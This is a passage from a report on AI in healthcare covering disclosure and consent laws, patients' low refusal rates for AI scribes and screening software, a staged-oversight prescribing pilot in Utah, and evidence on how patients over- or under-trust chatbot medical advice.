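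That makes the scheme hard to apply. A clinic would have to know how often its doctors defer to the software, and few clinics measure this. The clinic also assigns the level itself, and a lower level saves it time. Still, the time needed for consent is a legitimate concern. Kusterbeck reports that Rose and Shapiro, who have proposed a similar framework, consider the administrative burden of consent as well as risk. *Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics* suggests a conversation of 60 to 90 seconds, with a one-sentence notice, a short fact label and a question to check whether the patient understood. Ninety seconds would be a tenth of a 15-minute appointment.

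The two frameworks differ less in practice than they seem to. Stein and colleagues want at least a general disclosure for every tool, while Mello and colleagues would let organisations use some tools without notifying patients individually. But Mello and colleagues also want organisations to be open about their use of AI in general and to involve patients in governing it, so Ruth could find much the same information on the clinic's website.

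### What the law requires

No single federal law in the United States requires broad disclosure of AI in healthcare, but a patchwork of state laws fills some of the gap (Knutsson, 2026). Law professor Sara Gerke says in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025) that informed consent law does not necessarily require doctors to disclose AI in most cases, though there are exceptions and little case law.

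California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies when clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices use generative AI to write or speak to patients about clinical matters. The message must state that AI generated it and explain how to reach a human. The law doesn't cover messages about appointments and bills, or any message that a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed. Ruth's portal message, which a licensed nurse edited, would therefore need no label. Under this exemption, notice serves to warn patients that nobody has checked the text, rather than to tell them something they are entitled to know about their care. The exemption also relies on careful review, and doctors often miss AI errors.

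Two Texas laws reach further. Under SB 1188, in force since September 2025, practitioners who use AI for diagnosis or to recommend treatment from a patient's record must tell their patients and review the records that AI creates. A doctor in Texas would have to tell Ruth about diagnostic retinal software even after checking its answer. HB 149, in force since January 2026, requires providers to tell people that they are interacting with AI, no later than the day treatment begins or, in an emergency, as soon as reasonably possible. That notice fits a chatbot better than a program that reads scans in the background. Neither law gives patients a right to refuse the AI or have a human do the task.

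The EU AI Act of 2024 also sets different rules for different kinds of AI. Since August 2026, companies must design AI that interacts directly with people to inform them that it is AI, unless this is obvious. For certain high-risk uses, the Act requires organisations to tell people when AI helps to make decisions about them, and lets those people ask for an explanation of some decisions. These uses include emergency triage and eligibility for public healthcare, but not ordinary diagnosis. Most AI that reads scans is instead classed as high-risk because it is part of a regulated medical device. The Act requires human oversight of these devices but does not give patients the same rights to be told about the AI or to ask for an explanation.

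As passed, the Act applied its high-risk rules to the listed uses from August 2026 and to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 and August 2028. On either timetable, the rules do not yet bind a hospital that uses a device to read scans.

European data protection law may also give patients rights to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions and to avoid being subject to them, according to *AI-Enhanced Healthcare*. Using autonomous AI may therefore require a patient's explicit consent. The right to avoid automated decisions probably doesn't apply if a doctor contributes meaningfully to the decision, so whether Ruth has it depends on whether the doctor really examines her photographs or just clicks "approve". Even where patients can ask for an explanation, *The Right to Understand in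 Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) argues that neither this law nor the AI Act specifies what a meaningful one requires in a clinic.

### Asking permission to record

Lawrence and colleagues studied consent for ambient scribes at NYU Langone, a large hospital system in New York. In 2024 they observed and interviewed 18 clinicians who used a scribe and surveyed 103 patients who reported having experienced one. Of the patients, 81.6% consented when given a brief description of the technology, compared with 55.3% when given details of the AI's features, the storage of data and the companies involved.

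The drop suggests that many people who agree to a short request would not agree to a full one. But the patients were answering an online survey, and because the longer text added several details at once, the study can't show which of them put people off. Privacy is a likely reason, since 59.2% did not want the vendor to have their data and almost everyone wanted to know who could access the recordings.

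A full explanation also reduces the time a scribe saves. Suppose a doctor sees 20 patients a day and needs five extra minutes to write each note by hand. If patients refused at the rates in the survey, the doctor would spend about 18 extra minutes a day on notes with the brief description and about 45 with the full one. A clinic that bought a scribe to save time therefore has a reason to keep the explanation short.

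Some clinicians used the scribe selectively, relying on a "gut feeling" about which patients would dislike it. This spares some people an unwelcome question, but it replaces the patient's answer with the doctor's guess. Others thought that asking made patients suspicious, or that they had no time to ask. Lawrence and colleagues recommend telling patients before the visit, perhaps through the portal, and confirming in the room. Patients could also agree to a scribe for routine visits but not for discussions of mental health. That option would matter, because 35.0% said they would censor themselves about mental health if a scribe was listening, and 40.8% said the same about sexual health.

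No procedure will suit everyone. *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations* (Kathiramalai, Davis and Schaller, 2026) surveyed 55 patients at an English fracture clinic. Half wanted to be told about an ambient scribe, 13 did not mind and another 13 preferred not to be told. The most popular form of consent, chosen by 24 patients, was to be asked every time. The sample is small, but it suggests that a doctor who asks everyone at every visit will bother the patients who would rather not hear about AI, while a poster will not satisfy those who want to be asked.

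Official guidance is clearer about notifying patients than about refusal. Atiku analysed 74 official documents in English, of which 13 dealt directly with AI scribes. England's National Health Service asks organisations to be transparent about how scribes use information. Australia's safety commission accepts waiting-room posters, registration forms and booking information as notice. However, the privacy commissioner of Saskatchewan, Canada, wants a procedure to obtain and document express written consent, and New Zealand's medical council requires informed consent when AI records a consultation.

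Several Canadian bodies protect patients who say no. Manitoba's guidance lets patients refuse, withdraw or change their consent, and Ontario's privacy commissioner says that those who refuse must receive the same or similar care. Saskatchewan's checklist covers whether staff are available to take notes by hand. But Atiku found that few documents specify who does this work or whether appointments should change to allow for it. Without such arrangements, the doctor has to do the extra work, and a patient who can see that the doctor is rushed may not feel free to refuse.

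Atiku coded the documents alone and did not study what clinics do. Some clinics may handle refusals better than the guidance requires, and others may ignore it.

### LaRosa and Danks's proposals beside these rules

LaRosa and Danks suggested working through continuing education and bodies such as the American Medical Association to get doctors' training in AI independently approved, although state boards, not the association, license American doctors. Current rules require much less. Atiku found that guidance on AI scribes calls for training but does not consistently define how well a clinician must perform, who tests this or when to retrain clinicians after the product changes. The EU's rules for high-risk AI will require hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training, but will not require an outside body to approve each doctor's training.

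LaRosa and Danks's proposal for educated consent goes further than the Californian and Texan laws, which require only notice. New Zealand and Saskatchewan come closer for AI scribes, but a patient's signature doesn't show that she understood what she agreed to. The short check of understanding in *Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics* is nearer to the proposal. LaRosa and Danks hoped that the agency that runs Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, would lead insurers in making patient education a condition for using AI. This would give clinics a financial incentive to explain AI properly, and the NYU results suggest they may need one.

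For scribes, Ontario's promise of similar care is in one way stronger than LaRosa and Danks's human alternative, because it still applies once AI becomes the standard of care. For AI that reads scans, none of the laws described here guarantees that a human will read the scan without the software. California's instructions for reaching a human give the patient someone to talk to, but they don't guarantee that a human will do the task.

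The time limit on their human alternative could also let clinics end the duty to offer Ruth one, if enough of them use retinal software without asking. Bioethics Today's *AI, Informed Consent, and Fallacious Reasoning* rejects the idea that patients implicitly consent to AI once it is standard practice, because clinics may have made it standard by using it unethically. Tying the limit to evidence that the software does at least as well for patients like Ruth would avoid this problem, though it would not help someone who objects to AI for other reasons.

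### Staged oversight in Utah

A pilot in Utah is reducing doctors' supervision of an AI in stages, similar to the staged testing that LaRosa and Danks wanted. In October 2026, Becker's Hospital Review reported that the state had approved an AI from Nolla Health to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of skin treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

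In the first stage, the physician can stop a bad prescription before the patient uses it. In the second, the physician may find the error only after treatment has begun. In the last, a physician may never look at a given patient's prescription. Limiting the AI to skin treatments makes this reduction in review easier to justify than it would be for heart drugs, and it fits the proposals that tie oversight to risk.

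One hundred patients are enough to reveal frequent errors but not rare ones. If the AI made a serious mistake with one patient in 200, the chance of seeing no such mistake would be about 61% among the first 100 patients and about 8% among 500. Even a perfect first stage could therefore reveal little about uncommon reactions or unusual patients.

The stages also complicate what patients should be told. The company could truthfully tell all of them that physicians oversee the AI, which for the 50th patient would mean that a physician had approved the prescription. But the 5,000th patient would need to know that a physician might never see theirs.

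## What do patients do when AI becomes part of their care?

Patients rarely refuse AI when given the chance. In a 2023 survey by Nong and Platt, about two-thirds of US adults reported low trust in their health system to use AI responsibly. But in four health services that counted refusals, about 2% of patients or fewer refused. There is some evidence that distrust seldom leads to refusal, and some that the counts miss many patients who object.

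### How many patients refuse

The largest count comes from Northern California, where doctors used an ambient scribe more than 2.5 million times in about a year, according to Kaiser Permanente. Fewer than 0.5% of patients refused, according to a 2025 review of the rollout by Tierney and colleagues, cited by Lawrence and colleagues. Clinics had posters and a one-page handout, and doctors obtained consent before using the scribe, according to the American Medical Association's *AI scribe saves doctors an hour at the keyboard every day*. If the refusal rate applied to every use, there could have been as many as 12,500 refusals.

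For the GEMINI study, described in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026), a breast screening service in Aberdeen, Scotland, sent women an amended invitation letter with an information sheet, answers to common questions and instructions for opting out. Of the 17,421 women who attended between February and October 2023, 93 (0.5%) opted out.

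Those women had little to gain by refusing the AI. Two people still read every mammogram, and if the AI flagged a scan they had cleared, senior readers looked again. The senior readers reviewed scans from 1,345 women this way, recalled 55 of them and found 11 more cancers. Opting out removed only this extra check, so women who did so were probably concerned about privacy or disliked AI on principle. The count also includes only women who attended screening, so it would miss anyone who stayed away because of the AI.

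*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Google's mammography software at 12 sites in London. The researchers included every eligible woman who did not object. Forty-three women opted out, or roughly 0.4% based on the 10,878 cases in the data. In this test the software ran in the background and had no effect on anyone's care, so the women who opted out were refusing the use of their images in a study rather than care that involves AI.

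The figure for British general practice is higher and much less precise. *Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,003 GPs in August 2025 and found 141 who used AI scribes. Of these, 89 routinely asked patients for consent and 52 did not. Among the 89 who asked, 79 estimated that 10% of patients or fewer declined. These estimates rely on doctors' memories and are grouped into broad bands, so "10% or fewer" could mean one patient in ten or almost none.

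The most demanding of these tests took place at a Mayo Clinic hospital in Florida, where cameras and sensors in a patient's room stay off unless the patient agrees. *Documented patient consent for ambient video monitoring technologies in an academic hospital* (Godsey, Galloway and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the records of 9,522 patients, 95.8% agreed, 1.9% refused or later withdrew, and 2.2% had no completed answer. According to the consent form, outside companies might use the data to develop technology. Nearly all the Florida patients still agreed, although most patients in the New York survey by Lawrence and colleagues did not want a scribe's vendor to have their data. But the Florida form described cameras and sensors, so some patients may have been thinking about cameras rather than AI.

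### Why refusals can be rare when distrust is common

In New York, 18.4% of surveyed patients did not agree to an AI scribe even after a short description, while at Kaiser fewer than 0.5% of patients refused one. The two groups differ in many ways, but the more than thirtyfold gap suggests that patients who dislike AI in a survey may still accept it in a clinic.

One explanation for low refusal is the default, since both breast screening studies included women who did nothing. If inertia is the main reason, refusals should rise sharply wherever a clinic needs an explicit yes. The Florida hospital did need one, and its refusal rate was three to four times Aberdeen's. But even if every missing answer counts as a no, only 4.2% of patients went without monitoring. The default may therefore matter, but it can't explain why more than nine in ten agreed. Cameras are also more intrusive than software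 that reads an X-ray, which could account for the whole difference in refusal rates. And signing a form is the easiest thing to do with it at hospital registration, even though the official default in Florida was "off".

Some patients may distrust AI but trust the clinic to use it sensibly. One New York patient trusted the hospital network and assumed that its lawyers and compliance specialists had approved the scribe after rigorous testing. If so, people who trust the clinic less should refuse the same software more often. In Florida, 3.7% of Black patients refused monitoring, compared with 1.7% of White patients. Godsey and colleagues suggest that earlier experiences of health care may partly explain the difference, but they had no data on trust, income or education. Researchers could test the explanation better by asking patients how much they trust the clinic before offering them the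 AI, then recording who refuses.

Patients may also accept AI because little seems to depend on it. A doctor can correct a scribe's note, and the Aberdeen software could not overrule anyone. If so, refusals should increase as AI takes over more of the decision. Stated preferences fit this prediction, since 63.1% of the New York patients were comfortable with AI that writes routine notes, 42.7% with AI that helps plan treatment and 30.1% with AI that helps make a diagnosis. The recorded refusals can't confirm it, because clinicians kept control of the decisions in all of these settings. For the same reason, the 0.5% refusal rate can't be assumed to apply to an AI that diagnoses patients on its own.

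Patients can find it awkward to refuse, especially when the person asking is about to examine them. One New York patient wanted the front desk to ask instead, "so the patient doesn't feel pressured into saying yes." If awkwardness keeps refusals down, more patients should refuse through a portal or to a receptionist than to a doctor in person. The Aberdeen result counts against awkwardness as a general explanation, because women there received opt-out instructions with their invitations, before they met any staff, and still only 0.5% opted out. Awkwardness could matter more for scribes, where the doctor often asks at the start of the visit.

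Patients also can't refuse AI they haven't noticed. In the Pew survey by Yam and colleagues, nearly half of US adults were not sure whether a provider had ever used AI in their care. Among people with a postgraduate degree, 25% said a provider had, compared with 11% of those with a high school education or less. Some of that gap may reflect different clinics, but some of it is probably because more educated patients are more likely to read the notice. If inattention explains why few patients refuse AI, many who "accepted" it should be unable to say afterwards that the clinic used it. This would be easy to check by asking patients as they leave.

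A health system could tell most of these explanations apart with one experiment. It would randomly assign patients to see a poster with instructions for opting out, receive a portal message that requires a yes or no, or hear the same question from their doctor. Afterwards it would ask all the patients whether the clinic had used AI.

- If patients refuse more often through the portal than to the doctor, awkwardness is holding refusals down.
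- If they refuse more often through the portal than after seeing the poster, the cause is the default or inattention. Inattention is the likelier cause if few people in the poster group knew about the AI.
- If refusals come mainly from patients who had reported low trust in the clinic, the others are probably relying on the clinic's judgement.
- If refusals rise when the clinic repeats the experiment with software that makes diagnoses, patients are responding to the stakes.

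Several of these explanations could be true at once, and their importance probably differs between a mammogram and a conversation about depression.

### Patients whom doctors don't ask

Refusal rates also depend on which patients doctors ask. Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, interviewed 17 family doctors in the Toronto area, nearly all of whom were using scribes. Some did not introduce the scribe at appointments where they expected it to cause stress. One said of very sensitive first appointments, "I usually just don't bring it up." The New York doctors who went by a "gut feeling" about who would dislike the scribe did much the same.

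Not asking patients who seem likely to refuse can be considerate, but it leaves them out of the count. Suppose 50 of a doctor's 1,000 patients would refuse an AI scribe, and the doctor doesn't ask 40 of them, having correctly guessed they would refuse. The doctor then asks the other 960 and gets 10 refusals, a rate of about 1%, although 5% of all the patients object. Nobody has measured how well doctors guess, and a doctor who guesses badly would also skip patients who would have been happy with the scribe.

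Lack of time is another reason for doctors not to ask for consent. One Toronto participant, who worked at a walk-in clinic, needed two to five minutes of a 10-to-15-minute appointment to explain the scribe to a new patient. Some British GPs use the scribe without asking. One told Blease and colleagues, "I don't ask consent because it is just a scribing tool", and compared it to a dictation machine. Another relied on notices around the practice, including on doors and desks, so patients had to raise the subject themselves.

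Patients who agree to an AI scribe at the start of a visit may change their minds before it ends. A Toronto doctor described a patient who accepted the scribe but later, in a vulnerable moment, asked for it to be turned off. Another patient did not want a very sensitive problem recorded, even though the doctor promised to delete the recording. Others may leave the scribe on but withhold information. In New York, 51.5% of patients said they would censor themselves about illegal activity if a scribe was listening. A clinic that counts only refusals would miss this self-censorship.

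### Talking to an AI before the appointment

Clinics usually add AI scribes and scan readers to visits patients are already making. A study of Google's AMIE, a chatbot that asks about symptoms and suggests possible diagnoses, required patients to do something extra. The study, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), offered the chatbot to patients with urgent appointments at a Boston primary care clinic between April and November 2025. The team came mainly from Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, which runs the clinic.

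Patients typed their answers to AMIE, a chatbot, up to five days before their appointment. It then presented possible diagnoses for them to discuss with the clinician, who received the transcript and a summary. A physician watched every conversation live over a video call, ready to stop it if the patient was in danger or distress or asked to end it, but never had to.

The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent visits during the study, and 140 eligible patients agreed by phone to take part. Of these, 114 signed the consent form and began a conversation, 100 finished it, and 98 also saw the clinician and were included in the analysis. The 14 who began but did not finish had technical problems, departed from the protocol or turned out to be ineligible. The 140 who agreed make up just under 10% of the visits, but not all the others refused. Many were ineligible because the study excluded pregnant patients,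 patients with mental health complaints, people whose primary language was not English and people with only a phone to type on.

Patients' enthusiasm still seems to have been limited. The researchers offered each patient $25 for the conversation and raised this to $50 midway because recruitment was slower than expected. Participants were also younger than the clinic's usual urgent patients, more than half of whom were over 60. The study therefore shows how people react to AMIE once they have agreed to try it for payment while a doctor watches.

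Those patients completed a questionnaire about their attitudes to AI before the conversation, after it, and again after seeing the clinician. After the conversation, they saw AI as more useful and worried about it less, and this improvement was still there after the appointment. In interviews with 20 of them, patients often said they were sceptical at first but warmed to AMIE during the conversation. Some found it less intimidating than a clinician.

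It is hard to tell how much of the change AMIE caused, because every participant used it and there was no comparison group. Straight after the conversation, the physician who had watched it also spoke to the patient, answering concerns and correcting any mistakes, before the patient completed the second questionnaire. A friendly talk with a doctor could itself make patients feel better about AI. The evidence that the improvement lasted also covers only a short time, since the appointment came no more than five days after the conversation. A randomised trial could give a second group an ordinary online form and the same talk with the physician, then follow both groups for several months.

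Patients were also less sure about trusting AMIE than about liking it. They rated most aspects of the conversation favourably, but more of them chose a neutral answer when asked whether AMIE was honest and trustworthy and whether it would keep their information confidential. Few gave unfavourable ratings on either. This seems reasonable after half an hour or so with a chatbot. A patient can tell whether it asks sensible questions and explains things clearly, which gives her some basis for behavioural trust, but the conversation gives her almost no evidence about who will keep the transcript.

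### When patients turn to AI themselves

Patients can use chatbots without a clinic offering them, and no clinic records whether they do, so the evidence on chatbot use comes from patients' own reports. These reports are less reliable than clinic records but better evidence than people's predictions of what they might do.

In June 2026, 51% of US adults said they used AI chatbots, according to the Pew Research Center. Among those users, 55% had used one to get health information quickly, 50% to find out what was causing symptoms, 43% to get information at little or no cost, and 35% to ask about something they were uncomfortable discussing. About 15% of all adults (29% of chatbot users) had used one to help decide whether to see a doctor or other provider.

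Many people seem to use chatbots for health information without great confidence in the answers. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) reports that these users are more likely to call chatbots convenient than accurate. Using a tool that is free, fast and available at any hour does not require much trust, particularly for someone who plans to check the answer with a doctor.

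In the January 2026 poll reported by Ohio State Wexner Medical Center, only 42% of US adults were open to AI in their care, yet 51% had used AI to make an important health decision without consulting a medical professional. Some people who do not want AI in their care therefore appear to be using it to make health decisions on their own.

That reading goes too far, because the 51% may be a share of AI users only, although the medical center describes it as a share of all adults surveyed. The same release says that 62% use AI to understand symptoms before deciding whether to seek care. Five months later, Pew Research Center found that a quarter of all adults used chatbots to diagnose symptoms, while the figure among chatbot users was 50%, much closer to the release's 62%. If the 51% covers only AI users, the share of all adults who have made such a decision is probably nearer a quarter.

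The people who consult chatbots and the people who object to AI in the clinic may also be largely different people. If 51% of all adults had made such a decision and 58% were not open to AI in their care, at least 9% did both. If the 51% covers only AI users, there may be no overlap. An "important health decision" could also mean anything from stopping a medicine to choosing a sleeping position for back pain.

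Even people who did both would not necessarily be inconsistent. Ruth can close the chatbot, ask it again or ignore it, but she has much less control over software that her clinic chose. Younger adults, too, may object less to AI than to having someone else turn it on. Adults under 45 were the most likely to refuse cameras at the Florida hospital, at 3.2%, but younger adults are also among the most likely to use chatbots for health, according to Pew Research Center's *Asian Americans and younger adults are among the most likely* (2026).

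### Does distrust hold adoption back?

Much of the research linking trust to adoption asks people how much they trust an AI tool and whether they intend to use it, often in the same questionnaire. People who feel positive about AI will tend to score high on both, whether or not trust would lead them to use it. Stating an intention also takes little effort, whereas patients have to speak up to refuse an AI scribe or type in a question to use a chatbot. Where behaviour and stated intentions disagree, behaviour deserves more weight, although it also reflects any pressure or lack of choice the patient faced.

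Even when few patients refuse AI, trust can be a strong predictor of who refuses while having almost no effect on how many patients end up with AI in their care. Suppose a clinic offers an AI scribe to 10,000 patients. Half of them distrust AI, and 40 of these refuse. The other half trust it, and 10 refuse. Distrust has made refusal four times as likely, but if every distrustful patient came to trust AI, only 30 more people would accept, in addition to the 9,950 who already do.

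Clinicians' choices affect whether scribes are used much more than patients' refusals do. Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues (2026) report in *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* that doctors in a Stanford emergency department used an ambient scribe in 18.2% of 10,344 visits. Some patients may have refused, but if they did so at rates similar to those elsewhere, refusals would explain very little of the other 81.8%. Among the British GPs, 14% used a scribe, 39% intended to start soon and 46% had no plans to. Most of their patients will have no part in deciding whether a scribe is used.

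Cost and access seem to matter more when patients choose AI for themselves. In a West Health-Gallup survey of more than 5,500 US adults in late 2025, a quarter had used AI for health information. HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026) reports that, among those who had done so in the past 30 days, 27% said they used it because they did not want to pay for a doctor's visit and 14% because they could not afford one. More than half used AI to supplement their care, before or after seeing a doctor.

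Distrust probably limits adoption where using AI takes effort and people have a good alternative. About half of US adults do not use chatbots at all, and some of them presumably stay away because they don't trust the answers. The slow recruitment in Boston may have a similar cause, since those patients already had an appointment with a clinician and lost nothing by skipping AMIE. Ruth, by contrast, lives three hours from the specialist and the chatbot is free, so she may keep using it even if she believes only half of what it tells her.

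## When do patients trust AI too much or too little?

A patient trusts a chatbot too much if she acts on bad advice when her own judgement would have been better, and too little if she ignores good advice and gets the decision wrong. Calibrated trust, which is trust matched to accuracy, depends less on how much she trusts the chatbot overall than on which answers she trusts. For example, doubting half of its answers protects her only if the answers she doubts are the inaccurate ones.

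### What trust is worth

Four numbers determine how much the AI helps. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the AI is right, and *h* the share the patient would get right without it. Let *r* be the share of the AI's correct advice that she follows, and *w* the share of its wrong advice that she follows. Assume that she uses her own judgement whenever she doesn't follow the AI, and that the two err independently. Her chance of a correct decision is then:

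a[r + (1 − r)h] + (1 − a)(1 − w)h

When the AI is right, a patient decides correctly if she follows it or reaches the same answer herself, but when it is wrong, she has to ignore it and judge correctly herself. The table shows the results for a patient who would be right 60% of the time without the AI.

| How the patient uses the AI | AI right 90% of the time | AI right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
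| Ignores it | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Follows half of its advice, at random | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Follows all of its advice | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Follows 90% of its correct advice and 30% of its wrong advice | 0.906 | 0.69 |

With the better AI, she does 15 percentage points worse if she doubts its advice at random than if she follows all of it. Even if she is good at spotting its errors, she gains only 0.6 points over following everything. With the worse AI, following everything is worse than not asking at all, but the same skill at spotting errors gains her 9 points over ignoring it.

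The formula can be rearranged as h + ar(1 − h) − (1 − a)wh. Following the AI helps only when the AI is right and the patient would have been wrong, and harms only when the AI is wrong and she would have been right. If she can't tell good advice from bad, so that *r* equals *w*, more trust helps her when the AI is more accurate than she is and harms her when it is less accurate.

Sometimes the alternative to the AI is a doctor rather than the patient's own guess. If Ruth could easily see the eye specialist, *h* would be the specialist's accuracy, and she should trust the same software less. The formula is also a simplification, because it counts every error as equally bad and ignores that patients will often get the same cases wrong as the AI.

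### Answers that look alike

In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can tell good medical answers from bad ones. They took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer the public's questions, and had the language model GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians rated 56% of the AI's answers as high in accuracy and 44% as low. GPT-3 is several generations old, so those figures are out of date, but the findings about how readers judge the answers may hold for longer.

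The researchers ran three experiments with about 100 people in each. In one, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right 50% to 53% of the time, no better than a coin toss, and they were about as confident when wrong as when right. In another, participants rated answers without knowing the source:

| Answer | Called valid | Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | Would follow it (1 to 5) |
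|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| AI's, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| AI's, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |

People trusted the accurate AI answers more than the doctors' answers, and they trusted the weak AI answers about as much as the doctors'. The differences in willingness to follow the advice could all be due to chance. In the formula, *r* and *w* were probably close.

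The comparison is biased toward the AI because some of the doctors' replies on HealthTap were hurried and full of typing errors. The "low accuracy" group also included answers that most of the physicians rated only "maybe" accurate, and those physicians knew that an AI had written them. When six other physicians rated the answers without knowing the source, Shekar and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the AI and the doctors. Some of the "low accuracy" answers that participants trusted may therefore have been acceptable.

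Laypeople also seem to have trouble judging answers from newer chatbots, though the evidence is thin. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) had five physicians and ten laypeople rate answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The physicians saw clear differences between the three chatbots, while the laypeople rated them all favourably. Laypeople did place more trust in the Gemini answers that physicians considered more accurate. For ChatGPT, laypeople had more difficulty understanding the answers that physicians rated as more accurate and complete. Ten laypeople, with an average age of about 25, are too few to show how patients in general judge chatbots.

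Patients who can't check a chatbot's answer have to go by how the chatbot comes across. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can users trust AI doctors?*, surveyed 224 users of health chatbots in China. Those who saw the chatbot as honest and competent were more inclined to follow its advice. Among people who tend to find bodily sensations threatening, perceived competence mattered more and perceived honesty less. The survey didn't measure whether the chatbots were competent, so it can't show whether users' trust was well placed. Most of the studies Strong and colleagues reviewed had the same gap.

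### Too much and too little at once

The skin experiment from Columbia University did check whether people followed the right advice. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 623 members of the public each classify 12 photographs as showing either a harmless mole or a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The AI was right about 10 of each person's 12 photographs (83.3%). Participants got 69.7% right without the AI and 75.8% with it.

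All participants saw the AI's answer and a confidence score. Some also saw a map of the image regions that mattered, a set of similar photographs, or a written explanation from a language model. The written explanation had the largest effect, with a gain of 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and a loss of 21.1 when it was wrong. The confidence score alone led to a gain of 8.6 points and a loss of 14.6.

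If the participants had copied the AI on every photograph, they would have scored 83.3%, which is 7.5 points higher than their actual score. By that measure, they trusted it too little, although the losses look like a clear case of too much trust.

Participants trusted the AI both too much and too little. If their unaided accuracy was the same on the photographs the AI got right and the ones it got wrong, the formula implies that those who read written explanations followed about 44% of the correct advice and 30% of the wrong advice. Both figures would be higher if the photographs the AI got wrong were also harder for people. Either way, participants were only slightly able to tell good advice from bad, and they rejected a lot of good advice.

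The result also complicates the case against fluent explanations. Compared with the confidence score alone, the written explanation gained an extra 4.8 points when the AI was right and lost an extra 6.5 when it was wrong. The explanation therefore does better overall whenever the AI is right more than about 58% of the time, assuming people would respond in the same way to a less accurate AI. In this experiment, the overall gain was 7.7 points with the explanation and 4.8 with the confidence score alone.

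However, most of the improvement was on harmless moles, where accuracy rose by about 11 points. Half of the photographs showed melanomas, so the overall gain implies that accuracy on those rose by only about 1 point. The AI mostly helped people avoid false alarms and did little to prevent missed melanomas, which can be fatal.

### When the advice is to wait

Some errors are also worse than others when a chatbot advises someone how soon to get help. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes an independent test of it from February. The researchers wrote 60 scenarios, from minor complaints to emergencies, and three physicians decided how urgent each one was. The team ran each scenario in 16 versions, for a total of 960 responses, varying details such as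 the patient's race and insurance and whether someone played down the symptoms.

The chatbot did well on moderately urgent cases, but it recommended more urgent care than necessary in 65% of non-urgent cases and less urgent care than necessary in 52% of emergencies, according to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. It handled textbook emergencies such as strokes correctly, but in one asthma case it advised waiting even though its explanation listed early signs of respiratory failure. Alerts directing people to a suicide crisis line appeared more reliably in lower-risk scenarios than when the user described a specific plan.

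epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reports that the missed emergencies included diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood that could affect someone like Ruth. Playing down the symptoms multiplied the odds of less urgent advice by 11.7. If the chance of such advice were normally 10%, that would raise it to about 57%. A patient who types that her husband thinks it's nothing could therefore get less urgent advice.

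At these rates, a chatbot's reassurance is weak evidence that a patient doesn't need emergency care. Suppose 1,000 people ask about worrying symptoms and 50 of them have an emergency. At the rate in the test, the chatbot would give 26 of the 50 advice that was not urgent enough. Even if it sent nobody else to emergency care, 26 of the 976 people it reassured, or 2.7%, would have an emergency. That is lower than the 5% risk before they asked, but still too high to justify staying at home with chest pain.

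Real emergencies may be easier to recognise than the ones in the test. The 960 responses came from only 60 scenarios, so the 52% depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers chose. A later version of the chatbot may also do better. No patients took part, so the test didn't measure how many people would have followed the advice. In the experiment by Landrum and colleagues, people were less ready to believe advice that chest discomfort was only acid reflux.

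Other tests have found errors in ordinary answers. *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026) describes a test in which a fifth of the answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek were "highly problematic". That share may not match how often patients get such answers, because test questions are rarely a fair sample of what patients ask.

Scoring a chatbot's answers also doesn't show how well patients do when they use it. Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested this in a randomised study of 1,298 people in the UK. Participants read medical scenarios, then tried to name the likely condition and choose what to do, using either a chatbot or whatever they would normally use, such as a search engine. When given the full scenarios directly, the language models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models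 did so in less than 34.5% of cases, and they did no better than the comparison group at naming a condition or choosing what to do.

Participants often left out important details, and some chatbots mentioned the right condition but the participant didn't pick it out. A model's score on written cases can therefore be much higher than *a*, the accuracy of the advice a patient gets after describing her symptoms in her own words. Even a patient who doesn't distrust good advice may fail to follow it because it was one of several suggestions. The models in the study dated from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking patients for missing details.

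### What refusing good advice costs

Too little trust gets less attention than too much, perhaps because it leaves less evidence. Patients misled by a chatbot can show a reporter the transcript, but patients who ignore a correct AI warning may never find out that it was correct.

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, gives some idea of what such a patient could lose. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), which accompanied a paper in *Science* in October, compared the system with physicians on simulated cases. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI found the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency department cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

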